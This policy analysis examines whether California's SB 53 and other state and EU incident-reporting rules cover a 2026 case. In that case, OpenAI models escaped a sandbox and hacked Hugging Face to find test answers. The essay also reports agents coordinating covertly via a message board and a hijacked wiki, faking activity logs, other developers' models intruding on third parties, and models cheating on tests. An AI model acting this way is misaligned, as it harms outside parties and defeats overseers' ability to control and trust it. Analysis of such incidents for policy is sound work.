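*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law's text, lists only four items for a state incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A rival that read such a report would know that something had gone wrong but not how to check its own models for the same fault.

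Rival developers will not see these reports. California's SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. The state may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention other developers. CalMatters points out that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the receiving office pass reports to "other governmental entities", and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists much the same recipients as SB 53.

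Rivals therefore have to wait for the yearly summaries, in which the agency combines the incidents and removes the names. If a developer reported an incident in Illinois in January 2027, the state would not have to publish anything about it until January 2029, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. The summaries must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and a useful description of a failure will often compromise one of them.

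EU reports are fuller, because developers have to describe any failure or circumvention of their safeguards and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that the EU doesn't require developers to share the lessons across the industry. That idea is older than these laws. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that developers could design better safety practices if information about each developer's risks went to the others as well as to governments.

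### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attacker carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help.

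On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had been testing internally how well they could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. They got out, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no person told them to leave the sandbox or break into Hugging Face.

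In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) call it the first known cyber incident that unreleased AI systems carried out autonomously. It harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. Other developers have strong reason to hear about it, since they run similar tests on similar models.

### Applying SB 53's four categories

Arnold and Llerena examined California's definition of a critical safety incident to see whether OpenAI had to report the breach. The definition has four categories, and an event needs to fit only one.

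1. **Tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.** The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The breach injured nobody, so this category doesn't apply, whatever the agents took.
2. **Harm from a "catastrophic risk".** This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the kinds of conduct that the law lists here, and so is evading the developer's control. But the known damage came nowhere near the threshold.
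3. **Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI had arguably lost control of its models, but again they injured nobody.
4. **Deception of the developer.** The model must use deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

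Only the fourth category is debatable, and it applies only if all of its conditions are met. In July it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to finish the task. Investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception easier to show.

The condition about evaluations can be read in two ways. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking within a controlled environment, not an attack on an actual company. Their reading is closer to the text, which excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior".

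They think the last condition is the hardest to meet. Better hacking makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models, and an attack with limited losses is far less serious than one that kills 50 people. One could reply that the law itself lists what the models had just done, without supervision and against a real target, as a route to catastrophe. A court might accept that argument, but a company's lawyers have little reason to.

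The state did not accept it either. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before the evidence of faked logs came out, but the office did not change its position afterwards. In September, a spokesperson told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is a fair description of the law, but few such incidents involve a developer's own models attacking a third party.

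Arnold and Llerena also object that the law's definition makes reporting depend on facts a developer often cannot know until somebody has investigated, such as whether a model was being deceptive or whether an event points to a greater risk. Reports are meant to help establish those facts. Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, it would have had to give the state only a date, a reason and a short confidential statement. Its voluntary public account gave its rivals far more information.

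Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits of the leading developers.

### The disclosures that followed

The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents. On 20 July, a day before it admitted responsibility for the breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub. Within days of the breach becoming public, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

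In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to an incident the company had not made public. In May, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents.

The order of events suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's and Meta's. It may have given them more reason to disclose, because once the public knows that such things happen, people start to wonder about the companies that haven't mentioned any, and the second company to confess gets less blame than the first. Or it may have led them to search their own records for similar behaviour and find incidents they had missed. That would be better news for information sharing, because one company's account of its failure would have helped its rivals discover theirs.

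But there are other explanations for the timing:

- **The EU's new powers.** The Commission could impose fines under the AI Act from 2 August, and it launched an enforcement team on 31 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying that day that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them. If that is right, the approaching deadline may have led them to put the facts together, though the Act didn't require them to publish anything.
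- **Fear of exposure.** A company whose systems an AI agent has entered can announce it at any time, as Hugging Face did. A developer that expects this does better by speaking first.
- **A common cause.** Several developers' models became good at hacking at about the same time, and the developers were all testing for it. A cluster of incidents would produce a cluster of disclosures even if the companies paid no attention to each other.

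OpenAI said nothing publicly about the German wiki in July or August, while it was explaining the Hugging Face breach and asking California for a tougher law. This silence is evidence against the idea that the companies had become generally more open. An outsider revealed each incident before OpenAI publicly took responsibility for it, which is consistent with exposure having prompted the disclosures. But nobody seems to have forced OpenAI to mention the GitHub posting.

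KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had not disclosed any similar incidents, but that this didn't mean they had none. These companies had the same reason as Anthropic and Meta to fear that silence would look bad, but outsiders cannot tell whether a silent developer has nothing to report or hasn't looked for incidents.

The order of the announcements alone cannot show which explanation is right, because there were so few companies and so many events in the same two weeks. The simplest way to tell would be to find out when Anthropic and Meta first knew about their incidents. If they had known for months, OpenAI's disclosure or the EU deadline probably changed their minds about publishing. If they found the incidents in late July, they were probably searching because of what had happened at OpenAI.

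The EU's rules produced reports where California's did not. GovAI says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission confirmed a second report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box", but would not say when OpenAI had sent this one. The date would show whether the duty to report worked. If OpenAI reported the incident in the spring, it did, though other developers still heard nothing for months. The duty failed if OpenAI reported only after Reuters started asking about the incident.

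### What METR and Redwood could investigate

OpenAI let two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the breach, and they published their report in late August. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave each other notes, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some faked parts of their activity logs.

This was useful to every developer that runs large numbers of agents. A rival could check whether its own agents could communicate in ways its staff did not know about, and whether it relied on logs that the agents could alter. It would not have learned to check for either problem through a confidential report to the state.

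Mission Local also reports that OpenAI limited the investigation. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

So the report could describe what the agents did but not how the company performed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said the researchers had done a good job but had barely been able to discuss OpenAI's organisational failures. In July, Arnold and Llerena had listed questions that a proper investigation should answer, including whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents earlier that should have warned it of the danger. The takeover of the German wiki in May was such an incident, but it fell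 outside the 18 days.

This strategic withholding was unusual because OpenAI did it openly and with the investigators' consent. The investigators had good reason to agree, since they would probably have had no access otherwise. The result was still better for rivals than a company's own summary would have been. But OpenAI did not reveal which safeguards had failed to stop the attack and which had helped. Rivals would most want to know this after learning about the attack.

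### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief proposes seven changes to the reporting rules in the US states and the EU. The incidents of summer 2026 give a rough idea of what each change could achieve.

| Recommendation | What it might have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Developers would have had to report escapes that harmed nobody, such as the model that posted to GitHub |
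| Include training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI could not have argued that the breach was exempt because it began in a test |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI could not have chosen which 18 days to open to investigators |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face might have known within hours who was attacking it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators could have checked the faked logs against other records |
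| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI might have come forward about the German wiki sooner |
| Require plans to fix failures, follow them up, and share lessons across the industry | Other developers might have learned in May that agents were finding ways to communicate |

Only the last recommendation ensures that rivals learn something. The others mostly improve the information available to share, which is also worthwhile because current reports contain so little. The requirement to follow up on fixes resembles the nuclear industry's practice of checking whether each plant has acted on a warning.

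The safe harbour is unlikely to work well in the states unless the penalties also change, because a company that stays silent risks a fine of at most $1 million for a first offence. The EU is a more promising place for a trial because its fines are large enough for a reduction to matter.

Identifying agents may be the hardest measure to put into practice. It would help with agents that accidentally cause damage while following their instructions. But an agent that has escaped its developer's control may not keep any label its developer gave it.

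Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report incidents based on how likely they are to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, rather than on how much harm they caused. Reportable incidents would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of a developer's security. They would let agencies adjust the list so that developers could stop reporting kinds of event that everybody already understood. They also want governments to be able to pass information to companies that might be vulnerable, which would give rival developers a way to receive it that the present laws lack.

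### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls OpenAI the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

The company wants developers to be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, not only after release. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. Calvin welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

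OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow, however. It covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". The Hugging Face breach would qualify, but the GitHub posting probably would not. The takeover of the German wiki might not either, since a dormant wiki may hold nothing confidential. OpenAI proposed this wording before the public knew about the wiki.

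There is also a commercial objection. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that expensive requirements could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A year earlier, it had argued similarly against state rules, warning Newsom that young companies often cannot absorb such costs.

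The objection is weaker against reporting than against OpenAI's wider request. Writing a report costs little compared with training a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, and the fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Round-the-clock monitoring of models in training costs much more. Kimura himself thinks the rules could be necessary and also protect OpenAI from competition.

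### The case against wider duties

Cost is the most common objection to wider reporting, but even inexpensive reports could become a problem if there are too many of them. Arnold and Llerena mention METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If a developer ran 100,000 tests a month and a model did something unauthorised in 1% of them, a duty to report every such event would produce 1,000 reports a month from that company alone, and the serious ones would be easy to miss.

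Arnold and Llerena propose varying the reporting requirements by urgency. A developer would send a brief notice when something serious happened and the details once it had dealt with the emergency. Less urgent events would go into periodic reports. This would limit the burden, though the developer would still be the first to decide which events were urgent.

A second objection is that reports could leak. A government file describing how AI agents escaped from several companies would be valuable to attackers and competitors. California's legislators exempted incident reports from public records law, reasoning that releasing the information could threaten public safety. New York and Illinois also exempt the reports.

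Keeping reports secret addresses the objection about leaks but loses much of the benefit of reporting. Arnold and Llerena argue that most of the burden of reporting comes from producing the information, so it is wasteful to then keep it within a state agency. They also point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, contributed a great deal to public understanding of the Hugging Face breach in the first few days. As a compromise, an agency could send developers an anonymous technical warning that leaves out how to repeat the attack.

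Wider reporting duties could also discourage testing, as economic models of disclosure predict. OpenAI learned what its models could do by running a demanding test with the filters switched off, and it might choose an easier test if it had to report every surprise. SB 53 reduces this danger by not requiring developers to report deception in evaluations designed to elicit it.

Arnold and Llerena accept that a developer could avoid reporting by assessing less, so they propose minimum requirements for risk assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Minimum requirements can go out of date quickly. The law could instead keep the exception for evaluations but end it when a model affects anybody outside the developer. Developers could then keep a test private if it remained inside the sandbox, but they would have to report an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

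Some opponents of state laws want the federal government to act instead. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he didn't regret opposing it and that federal regulation would be better. No federal reporting rule exists yet, but the state laws would let a developer comply with an equivalent one instead, once the state had approved it. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include audits.

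### What had changed by December 2026

None of the laws in the table was a response to the summer's incidents. New York adopted the final version of the RAISE Act in March. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), ten days before Hugging Face announced the breach. On 8 July, the EU adopted changes to simplify the AI Act, but the duty to report serious incidents remained in force.

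Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, but these may not catch unreported incidents. The Act requires auditors to check compliance with its section on safety frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. A framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor could still come across an unreported one. However, the Act does not clearly require auditors to check that every incident was reported to the state.

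OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and there is no sign that the legislature amended SB 53 before the session ended. Newsom's office has told critics that the state designed the law to be updated. The law requires a yearly review, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but the review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which did not include the breach.

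New York may be able to move faster. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the new office can issue regulations requiring further reporting or publication, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to demand fuller accounts and to publish more of what it receives. It is less clear whether it could require reports of events outside the law's definition.

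The European Commission can now enforce Europe's rules, which have not changed since August. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit responsible for enforcement when the powers took effect, so the Commission will have to choose which cases to pursue.

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to report incidents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals as of 4 December, none of which would override stronger state laws. The one most relevant to withheld incidents, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice an incident without waiting for a report.

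California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary doesn't have to mention the Hugging Face breach, because the state decided that the breach did not meet the threshold.
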